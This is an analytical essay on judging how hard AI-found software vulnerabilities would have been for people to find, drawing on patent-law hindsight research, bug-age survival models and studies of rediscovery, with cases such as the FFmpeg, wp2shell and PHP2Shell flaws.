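When Mandel combined the two baseball studies, 34% of the foresight group and 71% of the hindsight group called the invention obvious. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. Lunney and Johnson report a wider baseball gap for the 2006 experiment alone, 24% against 76%. They also give 59% for the lure in hindsight, where Mandel later gave 54%. On Mandel's later figures, hindsight raised the odds of an "obvious" verdict four- to fivefold, compared with the doubling of odds that Fischhoff found. The two increases are not directly comparable, though, because a yes-or-no verdict can flip when a person's underlying estimate moves only slightly.

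Mandel also tested the legal safeguards. Some participants received a warning about hindsight based on model jury instructions. Others worked through the Graham steps or applied the Federal Circuit's suggestion rule. None of these significantly reduced the bias, nor did evidence of the objective signs. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006), which summarises the first study, reports that group deliberation did not help either. People in the hindsight group who called an invention obvious were also more confident than people in the foresight group. Zura adds that judges seem to be as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less.

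Lunney and Johnson doubt that this is bias. They note that the foresight group was asked whether "a" solution would be obvious, while the hindsight group was asked whether "this" solution was. A reader who cannot think of a solution in a minute or two will probably answer no to the first question, so the wording may well have widened the gap, although taken literally it should have narrowed it, since any solution would justify a yes. They also argue that we can only call a difference between two groups a bias if we know the right answer. Judges in the real cases were evenly divided on both inventions, and the jury in the real baseball case, which knew all about the ball, did not find that it had been proven obvious.

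They then ran their own experiment, about a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. Of the participants who did not know the solution, 48% said a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who knew it. A third group saw four candidate designs and was told that one was the real invention, but not which one. In this group, 38% called the real design obvious. A fourth group saw the same designs, but first had to write down how they would solve the problem themselves, and 58% called the real design obvious.

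Lunney and Johnson conclude that lay people overrate the difficulty of technical problems, and that knowing the solution may simply correct for this. Their numbers do not support such a strong claim. They treat the 58% as matching the hindsight group's 70%, but it is slightly closer to the foresight group's 48%. The third and fourth groups also had only about 50 people each. Still, lay people probably overrate difficulty in some cases. Dreyfuss describes a "wow" factor in high-technology trials, where complexity awes the jury.

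The third group's result suggests that estimators could try showing experts the real flaw among several plausible candidates. They would have to shuffle the order, because position may partly explain the group's answers. In the toothbrush list, 90% of the group found the first design obvious, and only 6% found the last one so.

Evidence from real decisions is consistent with Mandel's experiments. Tan (2022) used data on patent applications, including cases where examiners withdrew an obviousness rejection after the applicant objected. Tan argues that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into less familiar technology. If that holds for software, people are most likely to underestimate how hard a flaw was to find when the finder was working well outside their usual field.

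### When the skilled person has a machine

Officials normally allow the skilled person the ordinary tools of the field, which may come to include AI. Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), argues that once inventive machines are standard in research, the skilled person should be defined as someone using such a machine, or as the machine itself. Courts have traditionally assumed that the skilled person does not innovate and has limited knowledge, whereas a machine can innovate and consider all the prior art. Under Abbott's standard, more inventions would count as obvious as machines improved, until eventually all of them did and patents ended. Abbott does not regard this as a disaster, because inventions that machines produce easily would no longer need the reward of a patent.

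Abbott also hopes the test would become more predictable, since officials could ask whether a machine can reproduce the invention. Critics doubt this, and the test would be hard to apply. Officials would have to choose the model, the instructions and the number of attempts, and make sure the model had not already learned the answer. An older worry about incentives also applies. Dreyfuss reports Mandel's point that if officials measured skill accurately, patents would be hardest to get in the most advanced fields, and investment in those fields might suffer. Burk (2021) cites Abbott's article and a remark by the legal scholar Lyria Moses that technology seldom changes everything in law and that the problems it causes tend to be specific.

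The patent offices have moved more slowly than this debate. In 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public whether AI affects the level of ordinary skill, and Abbott was among those who sent comments on AI inventions. In April 2024 the office requested comments on how AI affects prior art and the skilled person. Neither request changed the test, which still refers to a person. The European Patent Office's guidelines describe a practitioner of average ability with the normal means for routine work in the field. Under that wording, an AI tool would count once it became normal equipment, without a new rule. Both offices have refused to accept a machine as a named inventor, but those refusals don't settle which tools an ordinary person may use.

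If Abbott's standard applied to vulnerabilities, Java4Shell might well count as obvious, because an agent flagged it in 20 minutes. That might suit patent officials, who want to reward only inventions that the tools don't make easy, but we couldn't use it to estimate how long people would have needed without the agent.

### What carries over to a bug or a proof

Patent law's practice of fixing the date, the level of skill and the available knowledge before judging obviousness applies directly to automated discoveries. So does Judge Giles Rich's image, from a 1966 case, of an inventor in a workshop with the prior art hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the unhelpful documents must hang there too. When the discovery is a bug, this means including the whole program and all the other suspicious functions.

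Estimates of how hard a discovery would have been for a human should not adopt patent law's assumption about what the skilled person knows. Officials assume that this person knows all the relevant prior art, including some that was secret at the time. Such a person would have known both of the old techniques behind the HTTP/2 attack, but real experts had failed to combine them.

Under American law, the inventor's own path is also irrelevant, so an invention found by accident can be patented just as one that took ten years of labour can. That rule doesn't suit an estimate of effort, for which a record of the actual search is some of the best evidence. The presumption that an issued patent is valid, and the high standard of proof needed to overturn one, don't belong in an estimate either. Dreyfuss argues that officials should set the bar higher because granting a bad patent does more harm than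 refusing a good one. This is a reason to choose a cautious rule, but it has no bearing on how hard the invention was.

In *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), Mandel proposes replacing the vague word "obvious" with the probability that a skilled person working on the problem would have reached the invention. Mandel also proposes that officials state where the difficulty lay. For Post-it notes, the hard part was having the idea; for an HIV vaccine, it is finding a method; and for Edison's light bulb, it was getting a known approach to work. For a vulnerability in a decoder, the hard part might be suspecting the decoder at all, or making the exploit reliable.

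Dreyfuss replies that the probability means little without a time limit, because somebody will make almost every invention given long enough. If a flaw has a detectability of 1% per hour, a searcher looking in the right place has about a 10% chance of finding it after 10 hours, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A claim that people "would probably have found it" therefore needs to specify the number of hours.

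Mandel's article also explains why many findings labelled "beyond human reach" may be ordinary. Small advances are much more common than great ones, so even judges who are right on average will mistake more small advances for great ones than the reverse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 machine findings would have been easy for people to find and 100 would have been hard, and experts misjudge one in ten of each kind. They will label 180 findings as hard, 90 of which would have been easy.

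## Does a bug's age show that it was hard to find?

People often treat a bug's age as proof that it was hard to find. They reason that if a flaw stayed in a popular program for 16 years, many skilled people must have looked at it and missed it. One of the best cases for this argument is a flaw in FFmpeg, a free library for encoding and decoding video that nearly every large video service uses. Anthropic reported the flaw in April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview found it with no human help beyond the first instruction.

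Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the cause in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice owns each part of the frame, and one reserved number in that table means "no slice". The slice counter has no upper limit, so it reaches the reserved number in a frame with a very large number of slices. The decoder then treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real and writes outside its own memory. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so it never reaches that number. The reserved number dates from 2003, but it became dangerous only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010, so the bug's 16 years are counted from then. Anthropic does not consider the flaw critical and thinks an attacker would struggle to use it.

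FFmpeg has had a great deal of testing. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that automated tools had hit the flaw five million times without catching it. That number is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because a tool can run a faulty line millions of times without creating the condition under which the line fails. A fuzzer that works by altering ordinary videos would almost never produce a frame with tens of thousands of slices. Carlini and colleagues add that every human reviewer since 2010 missed the flaw too, but they don't say how many there were or how long any of them spent on those lines.

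Microsoft has published similar bug ages for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes an audit with an AI tool codenamed MDASH that led to 59 bug reports, 33 CVE numbers and 38 accepted fixes. One researcher and one intern did the work in three months, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were over 20.

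### Survival depends on attention

A bug's age alone does not show whether it was hard to find or neglected, because its chance of staying hidden depends on how much attention it has had. If h is the bug's detectability per hour and A is the hours of attention, the chance that it is still hidden is exp(−hA), which is almost the same as the earlier formula (1 − d)^A when the hourly chance of finding it is small. If nobody opens a file for sixteen years, A does not increase, but an auditor who studies the file for two weeks adds 80 hours.

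Nobody knows h for a particular flaw, but an estimator who knows A can start with a rough guess about how h varies from flaw to flaw and then update it. A convenient guess is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 100 hours, which has an average of 1% per hour and puts most flaws below that average. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−100h). Multiplying this by exp(−hA), the chance of a flaw going unfound for A hours, gives exp(−(100 + A)h). This is another gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate that is one hour higher for each hour of fruitless attention.

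The chance that a flaw stays hidden for t more hours is therefore (100 + A)/(100 + A + t). It is one half when t equals 100 + A, so the median further search is 100 + A hours.

| Attention so far (hours) | Share of flaws that survive it | Median further search (hours) | Chance of success in the next 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 110 | 48% |
| 100 | 50% | 200 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1,100 | 8% |
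| 10,000 | 1% | 10,100 | 1% |

Any of the four rows could describe a 16-year-old bug. If the code has had 10 hours of attention, a competent person has about an even chance of finding the bug in two or three weeks of looking in the right place. If it has had 10,000 hours, the same person would probably need several years.

The figures depend on the starting guess. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 200 has the same 1% average but fewer flaws that are nearly impossible to find. It gives medians of about 87 hours for the first row and 4,200 hours for the last. The last median is still about 48 times the first, so learning A improves an estimate much more than refining the distribution does.

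The second column of the table shows a problem with the argument from age. Suppose that, before hearing of any flaw, we thought a piece of code equally likely to have had 10 hours of attention or 10,000. A flaw survives 10 hours 91% of the time and 10,000 hours 1% of the time. If we then learn that a flaw survived, the odds are about 92 to 1 that the code got only 10 hours. Someone who knows only that a bug is old should therefore suspect first that nobody looked. Survival is evidence of difficulty only when there is separate evidence that people did look.

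### How long flaws usually last

An age of eight or 16 years also means little unless we know how long vulnerabilities usually last. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average. The average was about two years for the browser Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a few flaws last many times longer than the average. The difference between projects need not reflect difficulty, because a flaw cannot be older than the code that contains it, and some projects rewrite their code much faster than others.

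In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code, over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over time, which suggests that sustained attention reduces the number left to find. The reduction was slow, with the old flaws having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

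The most direct evidence against using a bug's age to judge how hard it was to find comes from a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered them, and a quarter did so for more than nine and a half years. During that time, the flaws would have looked undiscovered in the public record, although someone had already found them and kept quiet.

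In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs from the commit that introduced each one to its fix. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, and about four years in some parts of the kernel, such as the drivers for a network used in cars. These figures aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's much higher average of eight years. Qu counted ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and included every traceable bug fixed over 20 years. Microsoft's tool could find only bugs still present in 2026, and a search on a single date over-represents long-lived bugs.

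Suppose, for example, that nine in ten new bugs last one year on average and the tenth lasts ten years. The average lifetime is 1.9 years, close to Qu's figure. But because the long-lived bugs accumulate, they make up slightly more than half of the bugs in the program on any given day. If new bugs arrive at a steady rate, a tool that found every bug present on that day, easy or hard, would find bugs with an average age of 5.7 years.

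The 59 bugs were also selected from a much larger output. NewsBreak's *Microsoft Systems Down, Shares Fall After Hours, Planes Grounded* quotes Microsoft as saying that the scan produced 26,502 raw findings, roughly 450 for every bug in the final reports. Many of those findings may be duplicates, false alarms or real bugs too minor to report. Microsoft also searched only some parts of the kernel. If those parts were older or changed less often than the rest, the bugs' average age would be higher regardless of how hard they were to find.

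Some kinds of bug last longer because they are harder to see. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, reports that race conditions, which cause harm only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, survive more than twice as long as other kernel bugs. iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years* describes one in the kernel's networking code. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, could crash servers on virtual machines within two minutes, but crashing a quiet physical server took about 14 hours, even with a program written to do so. Someone testing that server without knowing about the flaw would have had very little chance of seeing it fail. Still, the type of flaw may explain less than Qu's figure suggests, since Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within a project.

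All these studies leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet. Their lifetimes are censored, meaning we know only that each exceeds the flaw's present age, so averages over discovered flaws are probably too low. A sudden increase in searching will then turn up many old bugs, as happened in 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that from July to October people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in reports, and the share of old bugs among those with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The number of distinct people and groups credited with finding flaws grew by a factor of 2.6. Either more searching or better tools, which raise h, would produce this pattern. We can't separate the two effects using the records, which outside the kernel give the bug's age in only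 2 to 3% of cases.

### Measuring attention

Nobody logs how many hours skilled people spend on each file, but several records help estimate it. The best is a professional audit report, which usually lists the components in scope and the working days spent. If two auditors spend four weeks on 50,000 lines, they put in 320 hours, and a 200-line function gets a little over an hour if they divide their time evenly. Auditors rarely divide it evenly, so an estimator should ask which parts they read.

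The history of changes is easier to obtain. Each change to a function means that its author, and usually a reviewer, looked at the code. Code that nobody changes gets little of this attention. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers no longer require private reports for bugs in files that have a single maintainer and no changes for over a year, such as drivers for very old hardware. The rule is meant for handling reports, but having a single maintainer and no recent changes are also quick signs that code gets little attention. The method's weakness is that a programmer who edits a function is usually trying to make something work, and may never ask what an attacker could send to it. Whoever reorganised FFmpeg's decoder in 2010 must have read the code closely, yet that change made it vulnerable.

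Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also have useful records of where people have looked. Published fixes show only where people succeeded, but the programmes' rejected reports matter as much as the accepted ones, because even a wrong report about a component shows that somebody examined it.

Fuzzing leaves the most precise record because the tools can count how often each line ran. These counts should be kept separate from hours of skilled work. Fuzzers hit the flawed FFmpeg code five million times, but the number of hours skilled people spent on it is unknown.

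Even a famous program may have received little attention per line. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, so one careful reading at 200 lines an hour would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 years of full-time work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that an automated search of the kernel, costing about $1.21 million, found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges, or one for every 42,000 lines. Some may be very hard for people to see, but careful readers probably hadn't examined all the code that contained them.

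People also don't spread their attention evenly. Auditors start with code that handles passwords or reads data from strangers, because flaws there do the most damage and earn the largest rewards. Anthropic's team had its model work similarly, rating each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting bug and starting with the highest-rated files. This is sensible for a single searcher, but if 20 auditors with two weeks each all start at the top of the same list, the first files get read 20 times and the files far down never get read. Anthropic's team partly avoided this by giving each copy of the model a different file.

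### Why more fuzzing finds fewer new bugs

In a 2020 paper on the "exponential cost of vulnerability discovery", Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how many more machines fuzzing needs to find bugs faster or to find more of them. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took about twice as many machines. But finding more bugs in the same time meant multiplying the number of machines for each new bug. In their illustration, finding one more bug in 24 hours might require doubling the machines.

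A fuzzer finds the most detectable bugs first. If each bug in a program is half as likely as the one before to turn up in a given hour, and one machine finds the first bug in a day on average, then finding the second in a day takes two machines and finding the eleventh takes 1,024. Running 1,000 machines for a day would find about ten bugs, and running 1,000 more would add about one.

A flaw that has survived years of heavy fuzzing is very hard to find with that fuzzer, and another year of the same fuzzing hardly changes the estimate. But a method that works differently may find the same flaw easily. This has already happened in the Linux kernel, where fuzzing found many bugs that people reading the code had missed for as long as the bugs existed. Mu, Wu and colleagues report in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that the continuous fuzzing projects Syzkaller and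 Syzbot found more kernel bugs in three years than everyone had found in the previous 20.

This weakens an argument that Carlini and colleagues make for testing their model on such software. They reason that people audit these programs so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone, and that what remains is challenging almost by definition. That is a fair inference for bugs that a fuzzer can trigger. But a bug that fuzzers cannot reach may still be easy to spot by reading the code, and could remain only because few people have read that part. FFmpeg also still had quite a few bugs left, since several hundred runs of the model, at a cost of about $10,000, found further flaws in its H.264, H.265 and AV1 code.

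AI searches should eventually need more effort to find each new bug as well. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI bug reports by November 2026. Torvalds, who created Linux, thought that most other parts had not reached that point, and Lbath and colleagues found no sign that old bugs were running out in the code they could date. If they do run out, a bug's survival through repeated AI searches will be good evidence that it is hard for those tools to find, unlike the mere fact that a bug has gone untouched since 2010.

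### Did many eyes miss wp2shell?

The programmer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that if enough people read a program, every bug will be easy for somebody. Commentators returned to this "many eyes" argument in July 2026, when WordPress released a fix for wp2shell, the multi-step attack that PentesterLab discussed. The attack let a stranger take over a standard WordPress site without logging in. Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber had found it with an OpenAI model.

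In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, the security firm TrustedSec calls WordPress one of the most examined programs in the world, with over 20 years of scrutiny from scanners, bounty hunters and academics, and says the bug was in its core "the whole time". It concludes that people concentrate on the parts they already expect to be interesting, and that AI lets one person look at the parts nobody had got around to examining. TrustedSec admits it doesn't know how many people had looked at the faulty code.

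The dates do not fit the claim about 20 years. The attack needs two flaws. One is in the batch feature, which lets a program send WordPress several requests at once. After an error, WordPress mixed up the requests, so it checked a request under one set of rules and carried it out under another. The other is an injection flaw, which lets a stranger slip commands into a database query. WordPress (2026) lists both flaws in version 6.9, only the injection flaw in version 6.8, and neither in earlier versions. *One Missing Array Element* (Beardslee, 2026) explains that the batch feature arrived in 2020 but the mistake in it came with 6.9. Tenable, another security firm, finds that the full attack works only on 6.9 and 7.0.

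Version 6.9 came out on December 2, 2025, according to the hosting company Liquid Web, and the repair followed on July 17, 2026. The complete attack was therefore possible for 227 days, less than 3% of WordPress's 23-year history. The injection flaw is older. It was already in version 6.8.2, which WordPress (2025) had released by July of that year, so the flawed code had been public for at least 12 months. The flaw was less dangerous on its own, because an attacker normally needed a plugin or theme that passed untrusted text to it.

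In the survival model, any reading of WordPress's code before these versions adds nothing to A. Someone who studied the batch feature in 2022 and found no such mistake was right. Earlier reading may even have done some harm if later auditors skipped the feature because others had already checked it.

People were searching WordPress for security flaws during the 227 days. WordPress fixed ten security issues in two releases in March, then issued another release because some of those fixes were incomplete (WordPress, 2026). None of these releases fixed either wp2shell flaw. A separate team, credited as TF1T, dtro and haongo, reported the injection flaw before the July repair, so someone else had found part of the attack. Nobody has published how many hours people spent examining the batch feature in that time, which we would need to know to estimate how hard its flaw was to find.

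The wp2shell flaw is an odd example of attention clustering, though TrustedSec may be right that attention does cluster. The batch feature answers requests from anyone on the internet without a login, and auditors are supposed to check that sort of code first. The flaw was fairly hard to see if they did check the feature after December, but it may have been quite easy to see if they relied on older reviews.

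The rarity of such attacks doesn't settle this either. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls wp2shell the first attack of its kind on WordPress's core in nearly a decade. In ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026), WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg recalls a few similar flaws in 23 years, the last about five years ago. These reports could mean that such flaws are hard to find or that WordPress has few of them.

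### The oldest finds get the headlines

Public examples are a poor sample of what AI tools find, because old bugs make good headlines. TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers can crack Linux firewalls using a 21-year-old security flaw* and its *Linux users beware*, about a 12-year-old flaw, both lead with age and credit the discovery to Jérémy Jean of the French cybersecurity agency. ITPro's article on a flaw in the web server NGINX also leads with age, but it mentions Java4Shell too, which it dates to January 2023, so that flaw was less than four years old when Calif found it.

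Companies choose their examples as well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so the company could describe only a few. One of the three it presented in most detail was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, the oldest the model had found.

A large search will turn up very old bugs even if none of them is unusually hard to find. If the ages of 1,000 bugs follow an exponential distribution with an average of four years, the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated, the oldest will be about 30 years old on average, provided the program is that old. Anthropic's model had found thousands of flaws, more than in this example. Microsoft's audit fits the same pattern. Under an exponential distribution with an average age of eight years, about five of its 59 bugs would be over 20 years old, and Microsoft found three.

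To correct for this, an estimator needs to compare the ages of all the flaws a search found with the age of the code it covered. If the flaws are about as old as the code, earlier searchers probably removed few flaws of any kind, so an old bug there may be easy to find. If the flaws are much younger than the code, earlier searchers have probably removed most of the old ones, so a 20-year-old bug that escaped them is more likely to be hard to find.

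## What does it show when several people find the same bug?

We learn more from a second finder than from a bug's age, because we then know that somebody else looked in the right place and noticed the flaw. A separate team did this with one of the two wp2shell flaws. When someone finds a bug without knowing that others already have, security researchers call it a bug collision or a rediscovery.

A rediscovery shows only that people like the new finder could find the flaw. It doesn't show how many hours anyone needed. If that finder had an AI agent and a good hunch about where to look, a reference searcher with neither may still have had little chance of finding it.

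### Why a missing second finder means little

People have little reason to report a flaw once its fix is public, so the count of finders usually stops that day. Suppose the people searching a program would take an average of one year to rediscover one flaw and ten years to rediscover another. If the developers fix both flaws 30 days after learning of them, the chance of a duplicate report by then is about 8% for the easier flaw and 0.8% for the harder one. A duplicate report would therefore raise the odds that a flaw is the easier kind almost tenfold. But the absence of one would hardly change the odds, because 92% of the easier flaws and 99% of the harder ones would get no duplicate. If the flaws stayed open for two years, the absence of a duplicate would be much stronger evidence that a flaw is the harder kind, because only 14% of the easier flaws would have none, compared with 82% of the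 harder ones.

Records can also omit a finder who did report the bug in time. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017) that OpenSSL's own vulnerability list credits only Mehta. Criminals and intelligence agencies seldom report the flaws they find.

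People have also been searching some code less since April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026) estimates in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that after the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than before, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. So if the model found a flaw in one of those firms' products in June and no outsider reported it, this may be because the outsiders had moved to other companies' code.

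### How often people found the same flaw before AI agents

Three large studies measured rediscovery before AI agents became common and found rates from under 1% to over 20%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study of private exploits, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how often outsiders found and published a flaw that a private team already held. For each period, they counted how many of the exploits the team held at the start had become public by the end, then removed those before the next period. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. When they treated all 14 years as a single period, the share was about 40%. They point out that people can support almost any view of the collision rate if they don't have to state the interval.

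The yearly figure may also be too low. If the risk of discovery is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, the average lifetime of 6.9 years they reported implies that about 13% should become public each year. The gap probably arises partly because they took the median of very uneven years and partly because the stock included exploits whose status they could not establish.

Herr and colleagues instead counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to its developer before the fix came out. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of duplicates came within a month of the original report.

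The largest study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), covers reports of every severity, 25,358 about Chromium and 6,066 about Firefox. It separates stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

| Where the flaws were | Period | Sample | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
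| One private team's exploits | 2002–2016 | about 200 exploits | 5.8% a year |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 flaws | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 flaws | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 flaws | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 flaws | 3.5% |
| Chromium, stable releases | 2008–2022 | 8,152 reports | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development releases | 2008–2022 | 5,325 reports | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable releases | 2012–2022 | 3,002 reports | 9.3% |
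| Firefox, development releases | 2012–2022 | 3,064 reports | 12.4% |

The contrast is sharpest over short periods. Within three months, other people had also reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, while the private team typically lost less than 1% of its stock. The private team kept only flaws it could turn into working exploits, and its members may have searched differently from public bug hunters. Bounty hunters often run similar tools on the same browser for the same rewards. A browser's developers also see every duplicate report, whereas Ablon and Bogart could count a collision only if somebody published the flaw. OpenSSL's low rate is based on only two duplicates, and someone connected with the project told Herr and colleagues that a fix could follow a report within seven days.

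These rates are a poor measure of difficulty unless we account for how many people were searching and for how long. In Chromium, flaws in stable releases were twice as likely to be found by more than one person as flaws in development releases. But 1,297 outside reporters had found flaws in the stable releases, compared with 198 in the development ones, and the average fix took 81 days instead of 12. If we divide each rate by the number of reporters and the number of days, the ranking reverses, and the development flaws come out about 21 times easier to find again. For Firefox, the same calculation makes them only 1.4 times easier. The calculation is crude because the reporters were not all active at once and most duplicates arrive early.

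Atefi and colleagues also found that a flaw's chance of rediscovery fell quickly in the days after the original report, even when they counted only flaws that nobody had fixed yet. They infer that several people find a limited pool of easy flaws almost at once, while the rest may stay hidden for a long time. Rediscoveries may also come quickly because people follow each other. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, others rush to the same part of the code. Herr and colleagues doubted that all the discoveries in their data were independent, since bug hunters watch what well-known colleagues are working on.

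Severity affects rediscovery in two opposite ways. Large rewards draw more people to critical flaws, but minor flaws may be easier to see. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates were rarest among its most severe flaws, at 16.9%, and more common in the next tier down, at 28.1%. In Chromium, Atefi and colleagues found the highest duplicate rates among critical flaws, but low-severity flaws also had higher rates than moderate or high-severity ones.

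### Duplicate reports in 2026

Some open-source developers now get duplicate reports more often than any of these studies would suggest. Douglas Bagnall helps develop Samba, a free program for sharing files between different kinds of computer. In May he estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He was replying to Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who had seen several independent groups using language models report the same flaw while its details were still secret. Another participant in the discussion had argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

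Bagnall's figure is an impression rather than a count, and he gave no earlier figure for Samba. He added that the invalid reports had so far each been invalid in a different way. Groups that were merely passing on the same model's output would probably share some of its mistakes, so this suggests that the valid reports coincide because the bugs are real and the tools can detect them. It does not suggest that a person without the tools would find them.

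Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws may have several finders if everyone uses the same techniques. AI models make this more likely. Suppose a model reliably finds one flaw in ten and never finds the others. Two teams that run it on the same code will find the same 10% of the flaws. Two independent searchers who each had a 10% chance of finding each flaw would, on average, have only 1% of the flaws in common. In practice, the teams' overlap is less complete because their instructions differ and a model's answers vary from run to run. Models from different companies may still miss the same flaws if they were trained on much of the same public code and write-ups.

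An estimator needs to know which tools each finder used. If two people working without AI find the same flaw, that is evidence about how hard it is for people to find. If a person without AI finds a flaw that a model also found, we know a human could find it, though that person may have been unusually skilled or lucky. If two teams using AI agents find the same flaw, we learn mainly that such agents can find it. Researchers test the same thing when they deliberately repeat a search with another model. Public records seldom make these distinctions. Even before language models, Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when Google's automatic fuzzing system and an outside researcher had both reported it.

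### PHP2Shell and nginx2root

It can be hard to tell whether two teams worked independently, as with PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws that led Quang Luong to look at Java. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises a WIRED article, Calif found the flaws first and built exploits in early August 2026, and OpenAI and the Google-owned security firm Wiz later found them independently. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises a TIME article, dates Wiz's discovery to early August as well, but describes Calif's as a related flaw. The companies each reported to PHP's developers, then worked out the common source of the problems together.

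Wiz found the PHP flaw by accident. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an AI agent to check whether a known WordPress weakness would work against Drupal, another system for building websites. After eight hours the agent reported that it would not, but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. This is fairly good evidence that Wiz wasn't following a hint from Calif. The two teams' tools were less independent, though, because Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

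The better evidence about human ability is from 2024, when somebody identified some of the underlying issues but judged them too complex to exploit. So people could apparently notice at least part of the problem, and the obstacle was turning it into an attack. Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one." Wiz itself was less absolute in Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*, saying that one researcher with AI did in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. This implies that such a team could have done it.

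Attackers may have found the flaws too. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers run by Amazon detected attempts to use them about four days before they became public. UA.News reports that details began spreading online only about a day before publication, so the known leak came too late to explain the earliest attempts. Either somebody had found the flaws and kept quiet, or there was an earlier leak, which is quite plausible because about 15 people had been working on the repair for several weeks.

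ITPro reports that an AI platform called Xint was the first to identify the nginx2root flaw in the web server NGINX, and that several teams, including Rapid7 and Wiz, discovered it independently. The flaw is in the code for HTTP/2 and, like Java4Shell, involves a length that can drop below zero. It had been there since 2015, so its discovery by several teams in a short period suggests better tools, more searching or both. The teams may also have had a common reason to look there, because Codex had found an attack on HTTP/2 servers a few months before. The independent discoveries are good evidence that a team with AI could find the flaw in 2026, but weak evidence about whether an unaided auditor could have found it in 2020.

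### Estimating how many flaws both searches missed

The overlap between two searches can also help estimate how many flaws neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they might catch 82, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 99 includes 33 marked fish, then about a third of the fish in the lake are probably marked, so the lake holds about 246.

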